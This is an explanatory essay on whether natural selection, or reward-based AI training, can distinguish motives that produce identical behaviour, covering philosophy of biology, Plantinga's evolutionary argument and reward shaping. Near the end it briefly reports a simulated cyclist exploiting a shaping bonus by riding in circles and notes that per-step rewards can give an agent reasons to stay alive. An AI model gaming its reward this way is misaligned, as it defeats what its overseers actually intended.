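# Natural selection and the choice between equally fit motives

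## Fitness, motives and behaviour

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. It has shaped animals' bodies and behaviour and, in animals that want things, what they want. Biologists can often work out how a behaviour helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, but it is harder to establish what those ancestors wanted, because different motives can lead to the same act. Philosophers and evolutionary biologists have argued over such cases for decades, mostly about human kindness. A similar problem has arisen in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers train systems by rewarding results.

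Suppose a parent sees a small child crawling towards a fire and pulls the child back. The parent might be concerned for the child, and want the child not to burn for its own sake. Or the parent might find the sight of the child near the flames hard to bear, and act to get rid of the feeling. Or the parent might be thinking of what the other adults nearby will say if the child comes to harm. Real parents may well have all of these motives at once, in different strengths, but it is simpler to imagine three parents with one motive each.

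If the three parents always pull their children away equally fast and run the same risk of burning their own hands, their children survive at the same rate. Selection works through differences in survival and reproduction, and here there are none. The zoologist Alexander (1990), in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, held that selection acts most directly on behaviour, and on the underlying machinery only through its influence on behaviour. On his account, the goals people seek may be several steps away from reproduction. For example, they may seek reputation, which may go with power, which may go with wealth, which may go with the means of raising a family. Someone who pursues these goals may vehemently deny any interest in reproducing.

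The difference in motive starts to matter when circumstances change.

| Situation | Concern for the child | Relief from own distress | Fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent has to stay and watch; others will hear what happened | Pulls the child back | Pulls the child back | Pulls the child back |
| The parent can leave and feel better; others will hear what happened | Pulls the child back | May leave | Pulls the child back |
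| The parent has to stay and watch; nobody will ever find out | Pulls the child back | Pulls the child back | May do nothing |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how psychologists who study helping among strangers use the same two changes, an easy way out and a guarantee of secrecy, to distinguish rival motives. Walking away ends the distress only for someone who will stop thinking about what they left behind, and few parents could do that with their own child. Secrecy makes no difference to a person who fears punishment from a God who sees everything. So the table holds only for parents who believe that leaving would end their distress and that secrecy would protect them from punishment. Still, a distressed parent might accept a pill that took the distress away, which would be no use to a concerned parent.

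### What selection counts

Fitness, in biology, is an organism's expected contribution of offspring, or of gene copies, to later generations. The expected contribution is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Two sparrows that are alike in every respect and live in the same hedge therefore have the same fitness, even if a hawk takes one of them before it breeds. One philosophical account, the propensity interpretation, treats fitness as a probabilistic tendency of the individual, much as a loaded die tends to land on six whether or not anyone throws it. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* explains that versions of this account differ over whether to count offspring, close descendants, or perhaps relatives' descendants too. Relatives' descendants might count because relatives share genes, so an animal can pass on copies of its own genes by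 helping a sister to breed.

Population geneticists mostly work with relative fitness, which compares one inherited variant with another. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives the standard formula for the simplest case, organisms that reproduce without sex. If a variant makes up a share p of the population and has relative fitness w, its expected share in the next generation is

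p × w / w̄

where w̄ is the average relative fitness of the whole population. Say that half the population carries a variant with a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half a variant with a relative fitness of 1. The average is 1.05, and the fitter variant's expected share goes from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation and to about 54.8% in two. An inherited difference in motive enters this arithmetic only through w.

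### Two answers to "why?"

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Mayr asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes and thought all of them legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, it has inherited a constitution that responds to certain environmental signals. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to migrate. A mass of cold air also came through that day with northerly winds.

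Mayr called the short days and the cold air proximate causes, since they acted on this bird at this time. He called winter hunger and the inherited constitution ultimate causes, since natural selection had built them into the species over thousands of generations. A proximate mechanism is the machinery inside an organism that produces a behaviour, as opposed to the evolutionary reason for it. Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology came from people giving different kinds of answer to the same "why". Older writers, for example, had explained the tadpole's growing legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb countered that thyroid gland in the diet makes legs grow even in the youngest tadpoles, which cannot live on land, but both explanations can be right.

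Mayr also described two very different mechanisms by which young birds find their own kind. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving thing it can follow, which works because in the wild that is normally a goose. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as the song sparrow, and seeks the company of other young cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one. If it used the gosling's method, it would end up among sparrows.

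Mayr held that a bird starting its migration acts purposefully, because it carries an inherited program for doing so, but that "natural selection is definitely not" purposive. In the case of the parent at the fire, no designer had a motive in mind for parents to have, so nobody can settle which motive evolved by asking what selection intended.

### Wanting something for its own sake

A motive is an inner state that makes an organism or AI system favour actions it expects to bring about some result. Many proximate mechanisms are not motives, such as the reflex that pulls a hand back from a flame before the person expects anything. Some human helping may be more like a reflex than it looks. Gęsiarz and Crockett, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that learned habits and innate responses produce part of it without the helper aiming at a result.

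When someone has an aim, philosophers ask whether they want it for its own sake. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the bar on Main Street serves the best one comes to want to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental, meaning that the person has it only because they believe it leads to something else they want. Instrumental desires can form long chains, but each chain must start with an ultimate desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake.

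All three parents want the child away from the fire. For the concerned parent, this desire is ultimate. The distressed parent has it only because they believe the child's safety will bring them relief, and the fearful parent only because they believe it will keep the neighbours quiet. If either of these two lost that belief, they would lose the instrumental desire but keep the ultimate desire behind it, and would look for another way to satisfy it. A parent might also get the child away from the fire because of an ultimate desire to do their duty, to obey God's commandments, or to comply with whatever norms their society has about children.

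The word "ultimate" has two unrelated uses in this literature. Mayr's ultimate causes lie in a species' past, whereas an ultimate desire is one that an individual has now, and in Mayr's scheme it is a proximate cause of that individual's behaviour. Calling Mayr's ultimate causes "evolutionary" avoids confusing the two.

### Two meanings of altruism

Much of the older debate about motives is a debate about altruism, where the same sort of confusion is common. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson set out to clear it up in their book *Unto Others* (1998), by separating two concepts:

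- Evolutionary altruism, which many biologists simply call altruism, is behaviour that lowers the fitness of the organism that performs it and raises the fitness of another.
- Psychological altruism is caring about the welfare of others as an end in itself, and so having an ultimate desire that they should do well.

Someone who denies that people ever have such desires, and who holds that every ultimate desire is self-interested, is a psychological egoist.

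Evolutionary altruism depends only on effects on fitness, so it requires no mind. A worker ant that spends its life raising the queen's brood can qualify, though ants presumably intend nothing by what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* recommends adding up these effects over a whole lifetime. A vampire bat that regurgitates blood for a hungry companion loses food that night. If the companion later feeds the donor on a night when it has found no food, the donor may gain more fitness than it lost, in which case the gift was not altruistic in the evolutionary sense.

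A person can be one kind of altruist without being the other. The concerned parent at the fire is a psychological altruist, but probably not an evolutionary one, since saving one's own child usually raises one's own fitness. Couples who adopt an unrelated child instead of having their own lower their fitness, so they are evolutionary altruists, whether they adopted for the child's sake or because they wanted company in old age. In everyday speech, people also use "altruism" more loosely, for any behaviour that benefits others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on altruism mentions mother bears that risk their lives to protect their cubs. Calling them altruistic in this loose sense implies nothing about whether they act for the cubs' sake.

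A biologist can know everything about the fitness effects of parental care and still not know what parents want. Sober and Wilson asked whether selection would have favoured parents who really care over parents with some other motive, but their definitions don't settle the question.

### Learning from results

Comparing natural selection with AI training requires three more terms. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's actions, or their probabilities, in each situation. For a program that finds its way through mazes, it might give a 70% chance of turning left at a certain junction and a 30% chance of turning right. A reward function is a rule that assigns numbers to events, such as one point for reaching the exit and nothing for anything else, and so defines what a learning agent learns to bring about. In outcome-based training, developers score an AI system by the results of its actions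 and adjust it to score higher. The maze program runs thousands of times, and after each batch of runs an algorithm changes the policy slightly to make whatever preceded a high score more likely. Nobody has to write the policy by hand or understand it. But if the exit in every training maze happens to be a green door, a program that heads for exits and a program that heads for green doors earn the same points, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one they have made. These terms also apply to animals that learn. Sweetness works somewhat like a positive score and pain like a negative one, although natural selection produced the scoring rule rather than a programmer.

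Two motives are behaviourally equivalent when they produce the same actions in every situation that selection or training has tested. The three parents' motives are equivalent in this sense as long as none of their ancestors could easily escape the situation or count on secrecy. Any evolved behaviour with a motive behind it therefore raises two questions. The first is which motives were equally favoured because ancestors who had them would have done the same things with the same time and energy. The second is why, if there were several such motives, living people and animals ended up with some and not others. Both questions also apply to a trained AI system, with reward in place of fitness.

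## Why selection cannot separate motives that produce the same behaviour

A motive can affect fitness in three ways. It leads to behaviour, which helps or harms its owner's reproduction. The body has to build and run the brain circuits behind it, which takes energy. Other individuals may also notice it, and treat its owner better or worse as a result. Put together, the fitness of an organism with motive m is

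W(m) = B(m) − C(m) + S(m)

where B(m) is the average payoff to the behaviour that m produces, C(m) is the cost of building and running m, and S(m) is the effect of others perceiving m, which can be positive or negative. All three are in units of expected offspring. Adding them up is an idealisation, since a hungry brain costs more in a famine than in a good year, but it keeps the three effects apart.

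The average in B(m) runs over the situations that the organism might meet:

B(m) = q₁b₁(m) + q₂b₂(m) + q₃b₃(m) + …

Here q₁ is how often one kind of situation comes up, and b₁(m) is the payoff from the action that motive m produces in it. The sum depends on a motive only through the actions it produces, so two motives that produce the same action in every situation that comes up have the same B. Actions they would produce in situations that never come up have a weight of zero.

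Suppose some parents in a population are concerned for their children and the rest only want relief from their own distress. Both kinds look after their children equally well, so B is 2.10 surviving children for each. Suppose also that building and running either motive lowers fitness by 0.15, and that other people's reactions to the motive raise it by 0.05. Both kinds of parent then have a fitness of 2.00.

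Let p be the share of concerned parents, W_A their fitness and W_B the fitness of distressed parents. If children inherit the motive, the formula for the next generation's share applies as before and gives p × W_A / W̄, where the average W̄ is now pW_A + (1 − p)W_B. Subtracting p gives the expected change:

Δp = p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B) / W̄

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two motives are equally common and zero when everyone has the same one, because selection requires variation. With both fitnesses at 2.00, W_A − W_B is zero, so Δp is zero for any value of p. If 70% of parents are concerned now, the expected share is 70% in every later generation.

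Suppose that distress reduces a parent's fitness by 0.02 more than concern does, so that distressed parents have a fitness of 1.98 and concerned parents 2.00. Starting from 50%, concern rises to about 50.25% in one generation. The ratio of concerned to distressed parents grows by a factor of 2.00/1.98 each generation, so concern takes about 900 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, or roughly 23,000 years at 25 years per generation.

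Identical behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee identical fitness. It makes the B terms equal, but one motive may still lower fitness less than the other, or win its owner more trust. These differences can also cancel out. If a motive lowers fitness by 0.05 more than its rival but brings 0.05 more in help from the neighbours, the two have the same fitness, since only the totals appear in the equation.

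### Drift between equally fit motives

The equation gives an expected change, and the actual change in a population rarely matches it exactly. Some parents die in floods and others happen to have large families, for reasons unrelated to their motives. Drift is the change in a variant's frequency due to chance. When two motives are equally fit, only drift, new mutations and migration change their shares of the population.

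People carry two copies of most genes, so a population of N people has 2N copies of a given gene. Suppose a mutation in one copy turns concern into distress, with no effect on fitness. Far enough in the future, every copy will descend from one of today's 2N copies. If no copy has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that one, so the new variant has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to everyone, or 1 in 20,000 in a population of 10,000. The few neutral variants that do spread to everyone by drift take about 4N generations on average, which is 40,000 generations here, or a million years for humans. A population could therefore contain a mixture of equally fit motives for a very long time.

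Chance can also outweigh small differences in fitness. How small depends on the effective population size, N_e, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. N_e is usually well below the number of individuals alive, because populations sometimes fall sharply and some individuals leave far more offspring than others. A common rough figure for humans over the long run is 10,000. As a rule of thumb, selection is ineffective when the proportional difference in fitness is below 1/(2N_e). With N_e = 10,000, that is 0.005%, or one ten-thousandth of a child for parents who raise two children on average.

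The threshold isn't sharp. If each copy of a new variant raises fitness by a proportion s, and the population is an idealised one of size N, the variant's chance of spreading to everyone is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

For N = 10,000, this gives:

| Effect of the new variant on fitness | Chance of spreading to everyone | Compared with a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1% | Practically none | Practically zero |
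| −0.005% | 1 in 64,000 | 0.3 times |
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| +0.0005% | 1 in 18,000 | 1.1 times |
| +0.005% | 1 in 8,600 | 2.3 times |
| +0.1% | 1 in 500 | 40 times |
| +1% | 1 in 50 | 400 times |

Even a variant that raises fitness by 1% usually disappears, mostly in its first few generations, when only a handful of individuals carry it.

We can also use these numbers to estimate how rare a situation must be before it stops mattering to selection. Suppose that one parent in 1,000 ever faces a situation in which nobody will find out, and that those who fear blame then lose one of their two children. On average, fear of blame lowers fitness by 0.05%, which is ten times the threshold, so selection would be fairly effective against it. If only one parent in 100,000 faces such a situation, the difference is 0.0005%, a tenth of the threshold, and chance mostly decides which motive spreads.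 Two motives that are effectively equivalent in a small population may not be in a large one. In a species with an effective population of 10 million, the same 0.0005% would be a hundred times the threshold.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

A trait can also become common without being useful, because it occurs together with a useful one. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Selection *of* a trait occurs when individuals with it have a higher average fitness than those without it. Selection *for* a trait occurs when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population.

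Hearts pump blood and thump. In a population where some animals have hearts and others don't, the animals that thump are fitter on average, so there is selection of thumping. But the thumping doesn't make them fitter, so there is selection only for pumping. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, also describes a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. Its levels are separated by disks whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. After the toy is shaken, the green balls are at the bottom and the red ones at the top. The toy has sorted the balls by colour as well as by size, but only their size affected where they went.

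Breeders face no such puzzle about what they are selecting for. The philosopher Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, imagines a grandmother who grows zinnias for the market and keeps the ones that fetch the best price. These happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, and she can say so. Natural selection has no mind to consult. In Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), this became an attack on the theory of natural selection as a whole. Sober sets out the argument roughly as follows:

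1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, certain counterfactuals must be true, meaning claims about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, silent hearts that pumped would still have spread.
2. Such counterfactuals could be true only if natural selection had intentions, like the grandmother, or if there were laws about which traits are selected for.
3. Natural selection has no intentions.
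4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances.

It would follow that no heart was ever selected for pumping blood rather than for making a thumping sound. Sober rejects the fourth step. The gravitational pull on the Earth depends on the positions of the Sun, the Moon and everything else, yet there is still a law of gravity. Biology also has lawlike generalisations. The geneticist R. A. Fisher's model shows that if mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males are in surplus, there will be selection for producing daughters. This holds for any population that meets the conditions, including imaginary ones.

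The more direct answer is that selection for a trait is a question of cause and effect, which biologists can often settle. They could muffle the sound of an animal's heart without stopping it, and see whether the animal lives. If two genes always occur together in the wild, they can knock out one, then the other, then both. Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, gives the example of an animal whose skin colour always occurs with a certain colour in a hidden internal part. A predator spots the badly camouflaged skin and eats the animal. The internal colour played no part in this death or in a thousand others like it.

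In an update for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that they had never denied any of this. They agreed that one of the two traits causes fitness and that scientists can find out which, but held that the theory of natural selection has no way to draw the distinction. They also objected that if "selected for" simply means "causes reproductive success", as Sober defines it, then explaining a trait's reproductive success by selection for it is circular. But biologists usually want to explain why a trait is common now. Hearts are common because pumping blood helped earlier animals to reproduce and their offspring inherited hearts, and this explanation is not circular. Natural selection consists of such births and deaths, so once a biologist knows what caused them, no further distinction between the traits is needed.

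This answer works for hearts but doesn't help with rival motives. Pumping and thumping occur in the same animals, and only pumping helps them survive. In the simplified example, concern and distress occur in different parents, and each is all that makes its parent protect the child. If either parent lost their motive, their child would burn, but if the concerned parent had been distressed instead, the child would still be safe. So there was selection for each motive where the alternative was indifference, but for neither where the alternative was the other motive, because neither made parents do better than the other would have.

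Real parents may have both motives at once. If either is enough to produce the rescue, removing one changes nothing, and their effect shows only when both are removed. A biologist who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the rescue.

Fodor's draft considers whether natural selection favours creatures that really care about their children or creatures that care only about spreading their genes. If genes had intentions, he wrote, this question would have an answer, and we could find it by learning which kind of creature the genes preferred. Genes have no preferences, so the question can't be settled this way, and Fodor notes that "outcomes always underdetermine intentions". A question is underdetermined when the known facts or pressures fit several answers and do not single one out.

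Fodor's main example is a frog that snaps at flies. Nearly all the small black dots in the air around its pond are flies, so a frog that is after flies catches as many as one that is after black dots. By Sober's test, there was selection for catching flies, because flies feed frogs and blackness doesn't. But this identifies only which effect of the snapping was useful, not what the frog was after. Similarly, parental rescue evolved because it kept children alive, but it doesn't follow that keeping the child alive is what the parent ultimately wants.

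Some philosophers would close this gap by holding that a thought is about whatever the mechanism behind it evolved to deal with. On that view, the frog is trying to catch flies. But if we applied the view just as simply to the parents, all three motives would be about the child's survival, and we could no longer distinguish a parent who would take a pill to relieve their distress from one who would have no use for it.

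### Paul and the tiger

The best-known argument that selection does not fully determine the mind is mainly about beliefs. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Plantinga argues that nobody can rationally accept both evolution and naturalism, which he defines as the view that there is no God or anything like God. He argues that if unguided evolution produced human minds, they are probably unreliable, or at least we cannot tell whether they are reliable. A person who sees this has a reason to doubt everything they believe, including naturalism and evolution.

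Part of the argument concerns a prehistoric man called Paul, who meets a hungry tiger. He had better run. He will do so if he wants to live and believes that the tiger is dangerous, but Plantinga lists other combinations that would have the same result:

- Paul would love a tiger to eat him, but thinks this one probably won't, and runs off to look for a better prospect.
- He takes the tiger for a large, friendly cat and wants to pet it, and believes that the best way to pet it is to run away from it.
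- He thinks the tiger is an illusion that he often has, and to keep his weight down he has resolved to run a mile whenever it appears.
- He believes that he is about to run a 1,600-metre race, which he wants to win, and that the tiger is the starting signal.

In each case, a false belief and an odd desire get Paul running just as quickly as sensible ones would. All these combinations have the same payoff in the fitness formula for this one situation.

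Plantinga recognises that one lucky escape does not show that most of a creature's beliefs could be false. He answers that beliefs can be systematically false. Perhaps Paul thinks that every plant and animal around him is a witch, and can only think of a tree as "that tall witch" and of a tiger as "that striped witch". Then nearly everything he believes is false, although he eats the right fruit and avoids the right animals.

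The example of Paul is a smaller part of Plantinga's full argument than its fame suggests. Plantinga considers whether the content of a belief, meaning what the belief is about, affects behaviour at all. If a belief is a structure of neurons, he finds it hard to see how its content could affect behaviour, because the neurons would move the muscles in the same way whatever the belief was about. For illustration, he puts the probability that content has no effect at 0.7, and the probability that minds are reliable in that case at 0.2. If content does affect behaviour, which is the case Paul illustrates, he is willing to grant a probability of reliability of about 0.9. The overall probability of reliability is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. He calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable and says the probability may be impossible to estimate.

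In *Naturalism, Evolution, and True Belief*, Law (2012) questions whether a mental state's content can change while the neurons stay the same. He argues that the content depends partly on what the state makes people do. He imagines a scoring system in which a state needs 30 points to count as having a certain content. It gets 20 points for causing one behaviour in one situation and 20 for causing a different behaviour in another, and loses 12 if it causes a third. No single item is essential, but a state that causes only the wrong behaviour is unlikely to qualify.

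His main example is a thirsty person who will survive only by walking five miles south to the nearest water. Suppose that some brain state, combined with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south. That state is much more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than the belief that there is water five miles north, or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. The belief that there is water to the south is true, and the person who holds it survives. A state that sent thirsty people north would probably be the false belief that there is water to the north, and a person in that state would die. So selection tends to favour true beliefs by favouring the behaviour that keeps people alive, even if a belief's content does not itself cause that behaviour.

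In *Response to Stephen Law on the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Miller (2014) replied that Law has to show that such ties between content and behaviour are likely if naturalism is true, and not just suggest without evidence that they might exist. Miller argues that ties which favour true beliefs are no more probable than ties which favour false ones, and that there are probably neither, so the probability of the kind Law needs is at most 0.25. This symmetry is hard to accept, because Law's walker gives a reason to expect ties that favour true beliefs, and it is difficult to construct a similar example for ties that favour false ones. Miller's better objection is that ties strict enough to rule out Paul's odd combinations altogether are implausible, because people sometimes do the right thing out of a false belief. Ties that only make such combinations less likely may still leave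 a great many of them.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014) side with Law in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*. They compare Plantinga to someone who swaps the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys and claims that the keys have changed their meaning but the calculator still gives correct results. The key now labelled 4 still enters a 3 because of how it connects to the rest of the machine. Likewise, in their view, a brain state isn't the belief that snakes are dangerous if it never disposes people to avoid snakes, whatever else they want and believe.

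Boudry and Vlerick add an argument from path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier steps as well as on the pressures at work. Plantinga points out that bacteria survive without any beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick reply that most animals also survive without wings, but a bird that loses the use of its wings is still harmed. Similarly, once a lineage has come to rely on beliefs to guide its behaviour, false ones do harm. Plantinga is right that someone who believes a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not the belief is true, but eating it is fatal if the belief is false.

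They claim that beliefs which guide action should be roughly true in the situations that mattered to the creature's ancestors. They don't expect evolved minds to be accurate about everything. A quick rule of thumb may be useful despite some errors, and when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, it can be better to err on the safe side.

### Do odd pairings hold up across many situations?

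Paul's odd combinations were designed to fit one encounter. Suppose he sees fresh tiger tracks the next day. The Paul who wants to live goes another way. The Paul who wants a tiger to eat him may follow the tracks, hoping to find a hungrier one. The Paul who wants to pet a tiger may also follow them, at least until he sees it. The runner sees no starting signal and carries on with what he was doing.

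Law makes this objection in detail in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*. He grants that many combinations of belief and desire would produce any single useful act, but he doubts that evolution could make an unreliable way of forming beliefs work in general by adding suitable desires. A hominid who draws the opposite of the sensible conclusion from experience would see that those who eat live and those who stop eating die, and conclude that eating will kill him. If he also wants to die, he eats and survives. But he would also see that those who hunt and gather get food, and conclude that he will get food by staying at home. His wish to die then leads him to starve, because he wants food to kill himself with and stays at home to get it.

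Simple, regular errors are easier to compensate for. If someone sees every tiger as a rabbit, an innate urge to flee from rabbits will protect them from tigers. Law gives a harder case, in which a group has to get food from the far end of a narrow ledge, past a poisonous snake. One of them must distract the snake while another edges along and jumps over it at the right moment. One can contrive a false belief that would produce these movements, such as that a little man will give a tickling stick to anyone who walks along a white line and jumps after 15 seconds. But if the next meal lies across a gap that the group has to bridge with a tree trunk, the same belief would lead them all to walk off the edge.

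Suppose that an odd combination of belief and desire leads to the right action in 90% of the kinds of situation a creature meets, and that success in one kind is independent of success in another. The chance that it works in all 50 of 50 kinds is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For 200 kinds the chance is less than one in a billion, so combinations that get everything right must do so for some reason other than luck.

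Paul can believe that trees and tigers are all witches without harm because he still distinguishes trees from tigers as well as anyone, and the additional belief never affects what he does. If it did, for instance because he thought that witches can't be hungry, it could get him killed. The person who sees tigers as rabbits is similar, provided that the error is uniform. Given Boudry and Vlerick's calculator example, this may not be an error at all, since a state that tigers always cause and that always leads to flight looks a lot like the belief that there is a tiger. An apparently false belief that survives testing across many situations is either a correct belief under an unusual label or a false addition that makes no difference to action.

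This is good evidence that selection tends to produce mostly accurate beliefs about everyday matters such as food and predators. It is much weaker evidence for the accuracy of beliefs that did not affect what our ancestors did. Plantinga also has a general reply to critics of this kind, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes while discussing a book of essays on his argument. In that book, William Ramsey argued that the best explanation of why creatures keep finding food and mates is that they steer by accurate maps. Plantinga answered that this assumes that what a belief is about can affect behaviour. The reviewer thought that the philosopher Ruth Millikan had already explained how it can, and noted that neither Plantinga nor his critics in the book discussed her account.

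### What the replies leave open about desires

These replies depend on the fact that beliefs, unlike desires, can be false, and that acting on a false belief tends to go badly. Someone who wants to save a child for the child's sake and someone who wants to save it to escape their own distress don't disagree about any fact.

In Law's example, we infer from a person's walking south that they believe there is water in the south. The inference works because Law assumes that the person wants water. The same walk would also fit a person who hates water and believes that there is a lake to the north. Behaviour constrains beliefs and desires jointly, so one can infer either from it only by assuming something about the other.

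Still, the replies do narrow the range of desires that selection could leave in place. If selection tends to produce accurate beliefs, desires have to help survival and reproduction in combination with accurate beliefs. A Paul who wants a tiger to eat him, and who knows what tigers do, will soon be eaten. Someone who wants to die and understands what happens to people who don't eat will stop eating. Selection would therefore remove the strangest desires on Plantinga's list along with the false beliefs that made them harmless.

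Many desires could still make Paul run if all his beliefs were accurate. He might want to live, dread the pain of the tiger's teeth, be unable to bear the feeling that the sight of a tiger gives him, or want to get home to his children. None of these desires depends on a mistake to make him run. The three parents at the fire aren't mistaken either, since the child's safety really will end the distressed parent's distress and keep the neighbours quiet.

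As the number of situations grows, these motives also diverge less quickly than Paul's odd combinations. Wanting the child to be safe and wanting to end one's own distress lead to the same behaviour because making the child safe ends the distress, whether the danger is a fire, a river or a snake. As long as the parent's distress depends on the child's safety and nothing else within reach will relieve it, 200 kinds of danger separate the two motives no better than one does. The motives can lead to different behaviour only when the parent has another way to end the distress, such as an easy escape from the situation or a pill.

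If Law is right that behaviour helps to determine the content of beliefs, something similar is presumably true of desires. But the relevant behaviour includes what a desire would lead to in situations that have never arisen, so two motives can differ even if they have always led to the same behaviour. The distressed parent, for example, would take the pill if it were available, even if no such pill has ever existed. This difference between the motives is real and testable, but selection has acted only on what ancestors did in the situations they met.

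Boudry and Vlerick's point about path dependence applies only partly here. Once a lineage has evolved to act on beliefs and desires, its members need desires that lead them to do useful things when they are well informed. This rules out many motives, including indifference to one's own children in a species whose young can't survive alone, but it doesn't require any particular desire among those that would lead to useful behaviour.

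Motives that have long produced the same behaviour can start to produce different behaviour as intelligence increases. For most of human history, people who wanted sex had children whether or not they also wanted children. Because of contraception, the two desires now lead to very different family sizes. An animal that can't plan has few ways to satisfy a desire besides the usual one, but a better planner finds others, some of which don't produce the result that made the desire useful to its ancestors.

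If two motives lead to different behaviour in a new situation, selection could begin to favour one of them, at a rate that depends on how often the situation arises and how much the difference in behaviour affects fitness. But some descriptions of what an agent wants imply the same choices in every possible situation, so no new situation would allow selection to separate them.

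## Different reward functions, same behaviour

It is easier to work out exactly when two motives lead to the same choices if we represent each motive as a reward function. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. A concerned parent might get 10 points when the child is safe, and a distressed parent 10 points when their own distress ends. We will assume for now that agents want whatever their reward function gives them points for. This is a simplification for animals, and a more doubtful one for language models trained by reward.

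In the standard setup, the world is always in one of several states. The agent takes an action, the world moves from a state s to a next state s′, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent gets a reward R, which can depend on s, the action and s′. Later rewards count for less. A reward one step from now is multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, and a reward two steps from now is multiplied by γ². The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

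If every reward doubles, every policy's total doubles too, so the best policy is still the best. The same is true of multiplying by any other positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a less obvious change also leaves the best policy as it was. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and replace R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

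The agent now gets something extra for moving to a state with a high potential, and pays for leaving it. Engineers use such additions, known as potential-based reward shaping, to help programs learn faster. Over three steps, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, and as the number of steps grows, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. If the process ends in a final state, that state's potential must be zero for this to work.

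Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

### A child, a rug and a cot

Suppose a child can be by the fire, on the rug or in the cot. At each step, the parent can carry the child to the next place or leave it where it is, and the task ends once the child is in the cot. The parent gets 10 points for putting the child there, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For shaping, let the rug have a potential of 5 and the other two places a potential of 0.

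| What the parent does | Original reward | With shaping | With a one-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the child by the fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries it from the fire to the rug | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Leaves it on the rug | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Carries it back to the fire | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Carries it from the rug to the cot | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total for going from fire to rug to cot** | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |
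| **Total for going back and forth forever** | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |

With shaping, the parent gets about half the reward early, for getting the child away from the fire, and correspondingly less at the cot. The totals from the fire are the same as before. The totals from the rug are all 5 points lower, whatever the parent does next, so the best choice there is also the same.

The last column adds the 4.5 points for leaving the fire but subtracts nothing for going back. A parent with this reward function does best by repeatedly returning the child to the fire to rescue it. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions that don't come from a potential. In one of them, a simulated cyclist that got a bonus for riding towards its goal learned to ride in circles.

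Shaping also connects the dislike of distress with the enjoyment of relief. Let d be a parent's level of distress. One parent minds being distressed, and loses 0.1 × d(s′) points at every step. Another doesn't mind distress as such but enjoys relief, and gets d(s) − d(s′) points, which is positive when distress falls and negative when it rises. The second reward minus the first is d(s) − 0.9d(s′), which is exactly what shaping adds if Φ = −d and γ = 0.9. So the two parents have the same best policy in every environment, provided that distress is zero wherever the process ends. For example, if distress would otherwise stay at 8 forever, ending it immediately is worth 8 points to each parent. The one who enjoys relief gains 8 points at once, and the other avoids losing 0.8 points at every step, which comes to 8 after discounting. Both would want a pill that ended their distress equally, so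 offering them one wouldn't distinguish them.

Adding the same amount to every reward is also a form of shaping, with the same potential in every state, but only if the agent's actions don't affect how long it lives. If they do, gaining an extra point for each step gives the agent a new reason to stay alive, while losing a point for each step may make dying early its best option.

### What behaviour leaves open about reward

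People who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour face a similar problem, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts reward functions into groups whose members would all produce the same data. An observer can learn which group the agent's reward function belongs to, but observing more of the same behaviour won't reveal which member of the group it is. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants a policy that does well in the same environment can use any reward function whose best policy is also best under the true one.

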